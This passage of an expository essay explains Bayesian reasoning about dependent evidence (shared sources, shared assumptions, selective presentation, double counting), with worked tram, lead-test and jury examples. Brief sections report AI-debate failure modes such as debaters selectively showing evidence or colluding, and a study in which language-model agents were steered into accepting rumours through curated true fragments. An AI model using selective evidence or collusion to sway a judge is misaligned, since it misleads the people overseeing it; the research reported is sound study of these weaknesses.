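Suppose the consultants did nothing but read the census projection. The projection is favourable in 80% of cases where the line will meet its forecast, and in 20% of cases where it won't. Each consultant misreads the projection with probability 1/12, independently of the others.

A report is then favourable with probability 0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1/12, or 0.75, if H is true, and with probability 0.25 if H is false. One report is worth 3 to 1, exactly as the city thought. But three favourable reports are worth

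$$\frac{0.8\,(11/12)^3+0.2\,(1/12)^3}{0.2\,(11/12)^3+0.8\,(1/12)^3}=\frac{1065}{267}\approx 3.99,$$

and not 27. Two are worth 3.88 to 1, so the second report adds a little and the third adds almost nothing. The household survey counts against H at 4 to 1, and it now cancels all three reports. The verdict falls from 87% to about 50%.

However many consultants the city hires, the combined likelihood ratio of their reports can't exceed 4 to 1, the likelihood ratio of the projection itself. The reports can make the city sure of what the projection shows, but they can't make it sure that the projection is right. The same kind of limit applies to any set of arguments that depend on the truth only through one source. Their joint likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of the different things the source might show, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Here it is a weighted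 average of 4 and 1/4, and each favourable report increases the weight on the 4.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved this for juries. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the shared body of evidence. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for instance, the whole jury would see the same misleading hair. Adding jurors doesn't add evidence, so even a very large jury can't approach certainty. It could in earlier models, where jurors followed opinion leaders or schools of thought, as long as the correlation wasn't too high.

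This ceiling matters for any rule that requires a high degree of certainty. Suppose a court convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds 95%. If the odds of guilt start even and the jurors' shared evidence points the right way 90% of the time, their votes can raise the odds to at most 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Dietrich and List note that even a unanimous jury of ten million would then not be enough to convict.

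If the second and third tram reports are exact copies of the first, the three together are worth only 3 to 1, and the final verdict is 43%. The philosopher Barnett generalises this case: when we can predict with certainty that several thinkers will agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as the belief of one of them alone. Separate readings of the projection are worth slightly more than copies, 3.99 to 1, because they guard against a misreading. Alvin Goldman had appealed to the principle that further expert opinions add nothing if they aren't independent, but Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this is not true in general. The tram figures support Coady, though the extra opinions add little.

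The ceiling applies only to evidence from the projection. If each consultant had also done fieldwork worth 1.5 to 1, independent of everything else given the truth, the three pieces of fieldwork would together be worth about 3.4 to 1, and the city could multiply this by the value of the projection. One report on each of two independent projections, both as reliable as the original, would be worth 9 to 1, more than any number of reports on one projection.

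### A shared assumption

Arguments can rest on separate data and still share a premise. Suppose several teams study different districts of the city, but all assume the same figure for how many drivers will switch to the tram. The figure is sound with probability 0.8, in which case each study comes out favourable with probability 0.75 if H is true and 0.25 if H is false. Otherwise the figure is so high that every study comes out favourable whether or not H is true. Whether the figure is sound is independent of whether H is true.

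One favourable study has probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 0.8, under H, and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2, or 0.4, under not-H. It is worth 2 to 1, because the chance of a bad assumption has already weakened it from 3 to 1. The judge might expect agreement between studies to make up for this. It does so only at first:

| Favourable studies, all in agreement | Plain sum | Correct value | Probability that the assumption is false, from even odds on H |
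|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 53% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 61% |

The total falls after the second study because a third favourable study is a weak con, being slightly more probable if H is false. If H is false, two favourable studies would be unlikely under a sound assumption, so the assumption is probably bad (80%), and a bad assumption guarantees that the next study will be favourable too. If H is true, two favourable studies are unsurprising under a sound assumption, and the probability of a bad assumption is only 31%. The next study is therefore favourable with probability 85% if H is false and 83% if H is true. Five favourable studies together are worth slightly less than one, and the total approaches 1 to 1 as the number grows, because only a bad assumption would keep producing favourable results indefinitely.

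A single unfavourable study changes this, because a bad assumption could not have produced it. Three favourable studies and one unfavourable one are worth 9 to 1, about four times as much as four favourable ones.

The total falls only because a bad assumption produces favourable results more reliably than a true H does. If a true H also made every study favourable, each new study would raise the total towards a ceiling of 5 to 1.

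Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed the same effect in *Too good to be true*, using the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain that was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory tests for a trace element found in British clay, and the test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive tests in a row, then falls back towards 50% with further positive tests.

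The result depends on how the assumption fails. If 80% of the pots with the added element were British, the probability would settle at 80%, because a long run of positives would show that the pot had the added element. If the test still distinguished slightly between the two countries for these pots, the probability would fall and then slowly rise again towards certainty. A judge who suspects that arguments share an assumption therefore needs to ask both how likely it is to be false and what the arguments would have looked like if it were.

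Gunn and colleagues connect their analysis to the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the assumptions that the apparatus works and that nothing else has changed. Ten experiments with the same apparatus therefore all test the same assumption about it, and we can't tell from a run of favourable results alone whether the hypothesis is true or the apparatus is faulty.

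### A shared mechanism

A single process can also affect several arguments in the same way, even if they share no data or premise. The process may be a method, a model that writes the arguments, or an advocate's choice of which ones the judge will see.

An identity parade is a method of this kind. Each witness has a separate memory, but the police may have chosen stand-ins who look nothing like the description. Gunn and colleagues used an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses at a fair parade would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of parades are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased,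 the probability peaks after five, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

The 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and a real parade can be slightly unfair and still be useful. Gunn and colleagues suspect that more than 1% of parades are biased. They use the same reasoning to defend a rule in ancient Jewish law that required the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges for most capital crimes, to acquit any defendant it unanimously found guilty. In their model of the court, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity. The judges talked to one another, so the model's exact figures are unreliable.

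The Rabin–Miller test, which checks whether a large number is prime, is a cleaner example. Each round catches a non-prime with probability at least three quarters, so a non-prime has at most a 1 in 4^k chance of passing *k* rounds, and 64 rounds should make an error practically impossible. But every round runs the same program on the same machine. Gunn and colleagues estimated a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, over a month without error correction, a memory error would make the program pass every number. After about 21 rounds, such a memory error is more likely than a non-prime passing by chance, and more rounds can't make the memory error less likely.

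When a language model generates the arguments, the mechanism they share may be the request itself. A judge who asks a model for ten arguments in favour of the tram line will probably get ten, whether or not the line will meet its forecast, so getting them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Any weight has to come from facts in the arguments that the judge can check, and the model picked even those because they were favourable.

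An advocate's selection can remove most of the weight from evidence that is entirely true. Suppose that studies of the tram line are independent given the truth, and each is favourable with probability 0.75 under H and 0.25 under not-H. An advocate for the line has a number of studies and submits three favourable ones whenever there are at least three. A judge who takes them at face value multiplies 3 by 3 by 3 and gets 27 to 1. But the judge has really learned only that at least three of the advocate's studies were favourable, and the value of that depends on how many there were:

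| Studies the advocate had | What three favourable ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27 to 1 |
| 4 | 14.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 1 |

With twenty studies to choose from, an advocate could nearly always find three favourable ones even if H were false. How the advocate selects studies also matters. If there were ten studies and the advocate would have submitted every favourable one, the judge can infer from the three submissions that the other seven were unfavourable, and should count the whole package as 81 to 1 *against* H.

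The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model of AI debate also ignores how the debaters select evidence. An opponent who can reveal evidence for the other side gives some protection, because the judge then sees a selection in each direction. But suppose seven of ten studies favour H and each side shows its best three. The judge stays at even odds, although all ten studies together favour H by 81 to 1. Allowing for the selection doesn't help, because three studies on each side were equally likely to appear whether H was true or false.

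Kovařík and Carey list selective evidence, stalling and collusion among the ways a debate can fail. As one remedy, they suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, though they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. For the advocate with three favourable studies, the second debate would be about how many studies there were, and the judge would need some way to find out.

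Asking several judges to look at the same selection is a weaker remedy. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave language-model agents posts containing true fragments of news, selected and arranged to suggest a rumour that none of the fragments established. The agents often accepted the rumour, partly because they filled in the missing links. When several agents read the same posts and voted, or another model reviewed their reports along with the posts, the rumour was still accepted more than half the time.

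## Whether a shared cause always weakens the case

The shared projection, the shared assumption and the biased identity parade all made agreeing arguments worth less than their sum. This fits the common belief, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than evidence all of one kind, other things being equal. The thesis is a good guide in most cases but has exceptions. Whether a shared cause weakens a case depends on what the evidence would look like if something had gone wrong.

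### One source or two

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared two positive reports from one source with two positive reports from independent sources. Their model has five premises:

1. H makes some observable consequence more probable, and it affects a source's report only through that consequence.
2. A source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable, and the judge doesn't know which.
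3. A reliable source always reports correctly whether the consequence holds. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whatever the truth, and each of its reports is a fresh random draw.
4. Whether a source is reliable has nothing to do with whether H is true.
5. All the sources are equally likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, equally likely to give a positive report.

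For a simple case, let H be the claim that a house's water contains lead, and let the test kits detect lead directly, so that the consequence and H are the same thing. A cheap kit works perfectly with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is faulty and comes up positive 20% of the time, with or without lead. One positive result has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, if there is lead and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, if there isn't, so it is worth 2.25 to 1. Positive results from two independent kits are worth 2.25 squared, or 5.06 to 1. Two positive results from the same kit are worth

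$$\frac{0.2+0.8\times 0.2^2}{0.8\times 0.2^2}=\frac{0.232}{0.032}=7.25 \text{ to } 1.$$

Two positive results from a single kit support H more strongly than one from each of two kits, because a faulty kit comes up positive twice in a row only 4% of the time, whereas a working kit always does so if there is lead. From even odds on H, the probability that the kit works rises from 20% to 38% after one positive result and to 76% after two. Results from a second kit provide much less information about whether the first one works.

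To find when this happens in general, let *o* be the odds that a source is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Two positive reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of 1 + *o*/*a*², and two from independent sources have (1 + *o*/*a*)². Expanding the square gives

$$1+\frac{o}{a^2} > 1+\frac{2o}{a}+\frac{o^2}{a^2}.$$

Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by *a*²/*o* leaves 1 > 2*a* + *o*, so the single source is better if

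$$o < 1-2a.$$

For the kits, *o* is 0.25 and 1 − 2*a* is 0.6. An equivalent condition is that a positive report is less likely than not even if H is true.

| Chance that a source is reliable | Chance of a random positive | Two positives from one source | Two positives from independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 26 to 1 | 12.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 20% | 7.25 to 1 | 5.06 to 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |
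| 50% | 20% | 26 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

If random positives are common, agreement is weak evidence that the source is reliable. If the source was probably reliable from the start, confirming its reliability adds less.

The reversal is smaller when the consequence is only a clue to H. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, the consequence is 90% likely if H is true and 10% likely if H is false, and the other figures are the same as for the kits. Starting from even odds, two positive reports raise the probability of H to 80% if they come from one source and to 77% if they come from two.

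These comparisons all assume that both reports have already come back positive. A householder still deciding what to buy should choose two kits. Starting from even odds, someone who goes with the answer the evidence favors will be right about the lead 65% of the time with two kits, but only 60% of the time with one kit used twice, which is no better than using it once. Two positives are stronger evidence when they come from a single kit, but this advantage is offset by the times the kit contradicts itself, which prove that it is faulty and provide no evidence about the lead.

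### Random faults and fixed faults

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to the third premise because scientific sources seldom fail by giving random answers. If a hidden common cause makes a correlation misleading, running the same command on the same data will produce the same misleading number every time.

His other example is OPERA, a physics experiment that in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Most physicists suspected an undiscovered error in the set-up. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second identical run with the same result should have reassured them that the set-up was sound. Claveau thought it would have left them indifferent, since the same error would have produced the same result again. A second team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam with a different detector. Its experiment could not expose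 a fault in the beam, but it could expose one in OPERA's detector, which is where the fault turned out to be.

Claveau therefore replaced the random source with a biased one, so that 20% of the faulty kits always read positive and the other 80% always read negative. One positive result is still worth 2.25 to 1, and positives from two independent kits are still worth 5.06 to 1. But a second positive from the same kit adds nothing, because a kit that read positive once was bound to do so again. With fully biased sources, positives from two independent sources are always stronger evidence than two positives from the same source.

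The single kit loses its advantage once more than about 13% of the faulty kits are stuck rather than random. An argument is usually more like a stuck kit than a random one. A consultant who relies on a bad assumption today will probably rely on it tomorrow, so hearing the same conclusion from them twice shows little about whether the assumption is good.

### Partly independent sources

Most real sources are only partly independent. Two kits with different labels, for example, might have come from the same factory. One way to model this is to give the kits some probability of sharing a single state and treat them as independent otherwise. With stuck faults, two positives are worth 5.06 to 1 if the kits are fully independent. Even a 10% chance of a shared state reduces this to 3.9 to 1, and a 50% chance reduces it to 2.6 to 1. With random faults, a 50% chance of a shared state instead increases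 the value of two positives to 6.3 to 1.

Claveau used a more complicated scale, on which the probability that both sources are in the same state changes exponentially as the sources become more independent. He found that on this scale more independence could weaken the support for H even with biased sources, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

Landes (2020) showed in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that this scale sometimes produces negative probabilities, such as a probability of −0.03% that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards a positive report. Landes proposed the simpler mixture used above for the kits. With that scale, more independence always helps if the sources are biased, but Bovens and Hartmann's reversal still occurs for random sources under the same condition as before.

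Some of Claveau's exceptions involve only legitimate probabilities, so excluding the faulty cases doesn't remove them all. Landes blames them on the peculiar path that the scale takes between dependence and independence. They can also be too small for a judge to notice. For example, if each source has a 5% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has an 80% chance of being biased towards a positive report, moving from full dependence a tenth of the way along Claveau's scale reduces the value of two positive reports from about 1.07:1 to 1.06:1.

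Osimani and Landes also made the model more realistic by letting reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones lean towards positive reports without always giving them. Positive reports from one source can still support H more strongly than positive reports from two, but in a considerably smaller range of cases. This happens only if a positive report from the "unreliable" kind of source is stronger evidence for H than one from the "reliable" kind. That is an odd sort of unreliability, though it could describe a sponsored study that rarely misses a real effect and only occasionally reports one that isn't there.

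### Where the agreement comes from

Wheeler and Scheines, in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, asked more generally when agreement adds support. For example, two witnesses give the police the same detailed account of Mrs White murdering Dr Black. Their agreement looks like strong evidence against her until the police learn that the second witness was nowhere near the scene and repeated what the first had told her to say. White's guilt then no longer explains why the statements agree.

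A simple measure of agreement is the probability of getting both reports divided by the product of their separate probabilities. It is 1 if the reports are unconditionally independent and higher if they tend to occur together. The same measure can be calculated on the supposition that H is true. Dividing the second figure by the first gives what Wheeler and Scheines call focused correlation, a ratio that the philosopher Wayne Myrvold introduced. They proved that if all the individual reports support H equally, the pair with the higher focused correlation supports H more. Agreement by itself has no such connection with support, as the test kits show, starting from even odds:

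| Two positives from | Agreement | Agreement given H | Focused correlation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent kits | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 5.06 |
| One kit, random if faulty | 1.95 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 7.25 |
| One kit, stuck if faulty | 3.85 | 2.78 | 0.72 | 2.25 |

Using one kit increases agreement with both random and stuck faults, but it strengthens the case for lead when the faults are random and weakens it when they are stuck. Two factors correct the plain sum for dependence, one under H and one under not-H. Sharing a kit with random faults makes two positives 1.79 times as probable if there is lead and only 1.25 times as probable if there isn't. With stuck faults, the factors are 2.78 and 6.25. A shared cause weakens a set of agreeing arguments if it makes their agreement more probable by a larger factor when H is false than when H is true. A judge who discounts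 every dependent argument would therefore underestimate the case for lead when the faults are random.

Estimating these factors requires some idea of what produced the agreement. Wheeler and Scheines show that the causal diagram can sometimes settle whether agreement helps, hurts or makes no difference, without exact probabilities.

### Different predictions

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. A judge might check one prediction of H twice or check two different predictions. Claveau and Grenier found in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that checking two different predictions can be worse than checking one twice, even when the sources are probably reliable.

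Suppose a disease causes a distinctive rash in 33% of patients and, independently, distinctive nail marks in 33%. Each sign occurs in only 1% of people without the disease. A doctor relies on one observer, who has a 75% chance of being accurate. An inaccurate observer has a 33% chance of reporting every sign they are asked about, and otherwise reports none. Starting from even odds, a report of the rash raises the probability of the disease to 79%. If the observer reports the rash again, the probability stays at 79%. But if the observer also reports the nail marks, it falls to 67%.

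Most patients with the rash don't have the nail marks, so a report of both is rather surprising even if the patient has the disease. An observer who reports everything would explain the two reports better. The probability that the observer does this rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the first report and 67% after the second.

Independent observers don't entirely solve the problem. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two independent sources raise the probability of H to 85% if they report on the same prediction and to 79% if they report on different ones. Each source is reliable half the time, and each prediction comes true with probability 25% under H and 1% under not-H. Establishing either prediction would almost prove H, so the main uncertainty is whether the reports are true. A second report on the same prediction reduces that uncertainty more than a report on a different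 one.

These exceptions can arise only if a prediction is less likely to come true when H is true than to fail when H is false. Such predictions are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which tests that were better at clearing healthy people outnumbered those that were better at detecting sick ones. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their model, though, independent sources always give stronger support than a single source when both are used to answer the same questions, as long as independence is all or nothing.

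### Different methods

Scientists often judge independence by how different their methods are. The philosopher Ian Hacking, for example, trusted what several kinds of microscope all showed because the microscopes worked by unrelated physical processes. Stegenga and Menon use the term "ontic independence" for lines of evidence that depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Philosophers have often relied on this kind of independence, but it cannot replace independence given the truth.

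Methods may look more different than they are. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it in several species, using both electron and light microscopes and several techniques for preparing the bacteria. Biochemists purified mesosomes to study their function. Most scientists now think mesosomes were artefacts, partly because new methods of preparing bacteria gave different results. Stegenga and Menon classify this as a failure of ontic independence, despite the variety of instruments.

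But even completely different methods can fail to provide independent evidence. Suppose a blood test and a scan have nothing in common in their chemistry, physics or staff, and give positive results with these probabilities:

| Positive result | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test only | 40% | 10% |
| Scan only | 40% | 10% |
| Both | 5% | 20% |
| Neither | 15% | 60% |

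This could happen if one form of the disease shows up in the blood and another on the scan, while a different illness shows up on both. A positive blood test has a probability of 45% with the disease and 30% without it, so it is a pro worth 1.5 to 1, and so is a positive scan. If the two results are treated as independent, together they count 2.25 to 1 in favour of the disease, but they actually count 4 to 1 against it. Stegenga and Menon call evidence "dyssynergystic" when separate lines of evidence support a hypothesis less together than they do individually. The dependence here comes from the illnesses, so inspecting the two methods would not reveal it.

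Ontic independence isn't strictly necessary either. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two real methods rely on entirely separate theories. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but that theory is so well established that there is almost no chance of it causing errors in both. Methods need to differ only in their doubtful assumptions.

### When one expert has read the other's report

Dependence can also help when one source directly influences another. In *Integrating dependent evidence*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018) considered two experts, Bailey and Campbell, who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The odds of sabotage start even, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one scenario, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assumed that this lowers her error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and raises it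 to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

| Reports received | Probability of sabotage if the experts work independently | Probability of sabotage if Bailey has read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage; Campbell's report not yet seen | 80% | 84% |
| Both report sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey reports sabotage; Campbell reports none | 50% | 60% |

A judge who has only Bailey's report is better off if Bailey has read Campbell's, because her report then contains some of his information. Her overall error rate falls from 20% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. When the experts disagree, Bailey's report counts for more if she has read Campbell's, because she rejected his view after seeing it. Dependence reduces the support only when they agree, since Bailey may have been following Campbell.

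The advantage depends on the error rates. If reading the report reduced Bailey's error rate only to 15% when Campbell was right, and still doubled it when he was wrong, her overall error rate would stay at 20%, and her report alone would be worth no more than before. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how to set these rates. In a later paper, *Dependencies in evidential reports* (2020), Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues proved mathematically that dependence can be an advantage when reports are missing or contradictory.

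People seem to find this hard. In the 2018 experiment, 200 Americans estimated how Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, then said which scenario gave more support for sabotage, or whether the two were equal. Pilditch and colleagues worked out each participant's correct answer from their own estimates. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Participants chose correctly 59% of the time before any reports came in and 46% of the time when the two reports agreed, but they did no better than chance when they had only Bailey's report (34%) or when the reports disagreed (36%). They tended to prefer independent experts even when, by their own estimates, dependent experts gave more support.

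The effect of dependence may have been too small for many participants to notice. The median estimates of the error rate were 15% if Campbell was right and 36% if he was wrong. For someone who gave both answers, dependence would raise the probability of sabotage only from 80% to 81% with Bailey's report alone, and from 50% to 52% when the experts disagreed.

People also don't distrust every kind of dependence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) reviews experiments in which people failed to see that reports based on the same evidence were partly redundant, though they were better at allowing for sources with similar backgrounds. So someone who is too suspicious of an expert for having read a colleague's report may still not be suspicious enough when two experts have read the same file.

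## Double counting

A judge who gives two experts full credit for reading the same file counts the file twice. Double counting means giving dependent arguments the total weight they would have if they were independent. To measure the error for *k* arguments, subtract their true joint weight from the plain sum:

$$\text{excess weight}=(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_k)-w_{\text{joint}}$$

The joint weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of all *k* pieces of evidence taken together. For the three tram reports that relied only on the census projection, the plain sum of the weights is 14.3 decibans and the joint weight is 6.0. Using the plain sum overstates the weight by 8.3 decibans, which makes the odds on H almost seven times too high.

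Dependent pros can also have a negative excess. Two positive results from the lead kit with random faults were worth 8.6 decibans, while the plain sum gives only 7.0. Cons can be double counted too. If a judge overcounts both sides by the same number of decibans, the errors cancel, but nothing ensures that the overcounts are equal.

### The effective number of arguments

Another way to describe the error is to give the effective number of arguments, which is how many independent arguments of the same strength would carry the same total weight. The three readings of the projection are together worth 6.0 decibans and one alone is worth 4.8, so their effective number is 1.26.

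A simple formula covers arguments that are equally strong and equally correlated. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler studied it in 1985 for experts' forecasts. Suppose each of *k* reports gives a number, such as a ridership estimate. Each number is the sum of a true level, which depends on whether H is true, and an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. Because ρ measures only the correlation between errors, it excludes the harmless correlation that arises when good reports track the same truth.

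The variance of the sum of the errors is *k* variances plus *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, or *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho].$$

The average of *m* independent errors would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

This holds whatever the distribution of the errors. To apply the formula to weights, we also need to assume that the errors are jointly normal (Gaussian), with the same variance and correlation whether H is true or false. The joint weight is then exactly the sum of the individual weights divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. If the three tram reports met these conditions with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.5 independent reports, worth 5.2 to 1. With the household survey included, the probability that the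 line meets its forecast would be about 57% rather than 87%.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *k* gives 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*], which levels off at 1/ρ as *k* grows:

| Correlation between errors | 3 arguments | 10 arguments | 100 arguments | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

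The value of adding more reports has a ceiling because averaging removes only the errors peculiar to each report. Errors the reports share remain, however many there are. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two reports, almost halves the value of ten.

The formula is only a rough guide for reports that are simply favourable or unfavourable. The errors in the three readings of the projection have a correlation of 0.59, for which the formula gives an effective number of 1.37 and a ceiling of 1.69. The true effective number is 1.26 and barely rises with more readings. The formula fails for the studies that shared a doubtful assumption. Five favourable ones were worth less than one, but the formula never gives less than 1 for a positive correlation. It also fails for the kit with random faults, because the kit's two positives are worth 2.4 independent ones even though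 its errors are positively correlated. Exact weights for partly dependent reports require the probabilities of the whole set of results.

### Four routes into the error

The simplest way to double count is to treat copies of one report as separate reports, as when someone reads the same news-agency story in five papers and counts it five times. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a program that detects near-duplicates on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. It linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection, so many copies had no partner in it. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced the same press release and 1 came from an aggregator. The other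 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

Rewording is harder to spot. "The tram will attract commuters" and "People will take the tram to work" are a single pro, and if it is worth 3 to 1, listing both makes it look worth 9 to 1. The program in the news study compared runs of five words. It detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded without changing the facts.

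A judge can also draw several conclusions from one piece of evidence. Suppose a planner infers from the census projection that more commuters, schoolchildren and shoppers will live near the line. Each is a reason to expect more passengers, but without other evidence, all three depend on the projection, which is worth 4 to 1. Counting each at 4 to 1 would wrongly give 64 to 1. If the planner also checks school enrolment records, those are new evidence and should count for whatever they add.

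Finally, the same premise can appear both as an argument and as support for another argument. Suppose the city's list of pros includes the projection, at 4 to 1, and a favourable report from a consultant who only read the projection, at 3 to 1. The plain sum makes the pair worth 12 to 1, but it is worth only 4 to 1, because someone who has already seen the projection learns nothing more about the tram from the report. This is easy to miss because the projection is about population and the report is about ridership. The city can either remove the projection from the list or count only what the report adds to it.

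### Experiments with people

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people double count when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and were paid for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of the same quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could work out the other three estimates from these, so both groups had the same information.

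In one task, the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives 9.88, because A's estimate has a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. In this case the mistaken average happens to be closer to the true number. In another task, the container held 46,422 items and A's estimate was only 12,340. The correct average was 38,911, but averaging the four messages gives 25,625.

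Averaging the messages makes people's guesses depend too much on A, though not too high or too low overall. The variance of the guess rises by 75%, so it is only as accurate as a guess based on about 2.3 independent estimates, even though four are available.

Participants first had to answer questions showing that they understood how the messages arose, and they had five minutes for each task. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report results on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the plain average of the messages. The median was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the raw estimates. Most individuals were close to one end of the scale or the other. In a version with higher stakes, the median for people who saw averages was still 0.65.

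Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people mostly fail to notice the shared source or think through what it implies, although they can do the calculation once they focus on it. The median fell to 0 when there were only two messages, and rose to 0.25 when more messages were added without making the arithmetic harder. When the same people saw both the raw estimates and the averages in different tasks, the vast majority answered correctly.

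In *Any consensus will do*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018) studied a similar mistake with agreeing sources. They compared a "true consensus", where the sources reached their conclusions independently, with a "false consensus", where they all relied on one primary source. Participants were equally confident in both. The same team found this again in the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), which gave the effect its name.

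Some confidence in a false consensus can be reasonable, because a journalist who repeats a claim may have checked it first. But this does not justify *equal* confidence unless the checking was as informative as new sources would have been. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the computers that passed on the averages could not check anything, so participants had no such reason to trust the repeated estimate.

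### Language models that count copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had almost no evidence except the reports. Each model read one, three, five or ten identical reports of a claim, attributed to different invented outlets, and judged whether the claim was true. In some trials with three or ten copies, the researchers added a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. Without reports, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

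| False claims accepted by | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies, with note | 10 copies, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

A model that counted the copies as one report would have roughly the same figure across its row. The figures for Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models that ran locally, change a lot. Going from one report to three made phi4 accept 55 more of the 80 claims and reject none that it had accepted before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from one report to three was small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could raise its figure only slightly.

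With three copies, the note had no significant effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It accepted 64% of the claims from one report, but none from three reports with a note that they were really one. It also rejected every *true* claim about an invented person that carried the note. When it could answer "Unsure", it always did. Metales and colleagues therefore think that it treated the note as a warning and did not use it to count sources.

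The small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt alone doesn't explain this for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Llama 3.2 fell to 40% in that test, so length may partly explain its result.

The models used different clues to judge whether reports were separate. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports from different outlets, but 100% after three differently worded ones. When it was told that the differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, it accepted only 36%. Neither a new outlet name nor new wording shows that anyone gathered new evidence, so a single source can use both to pass as several.

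### When repetition has little effect

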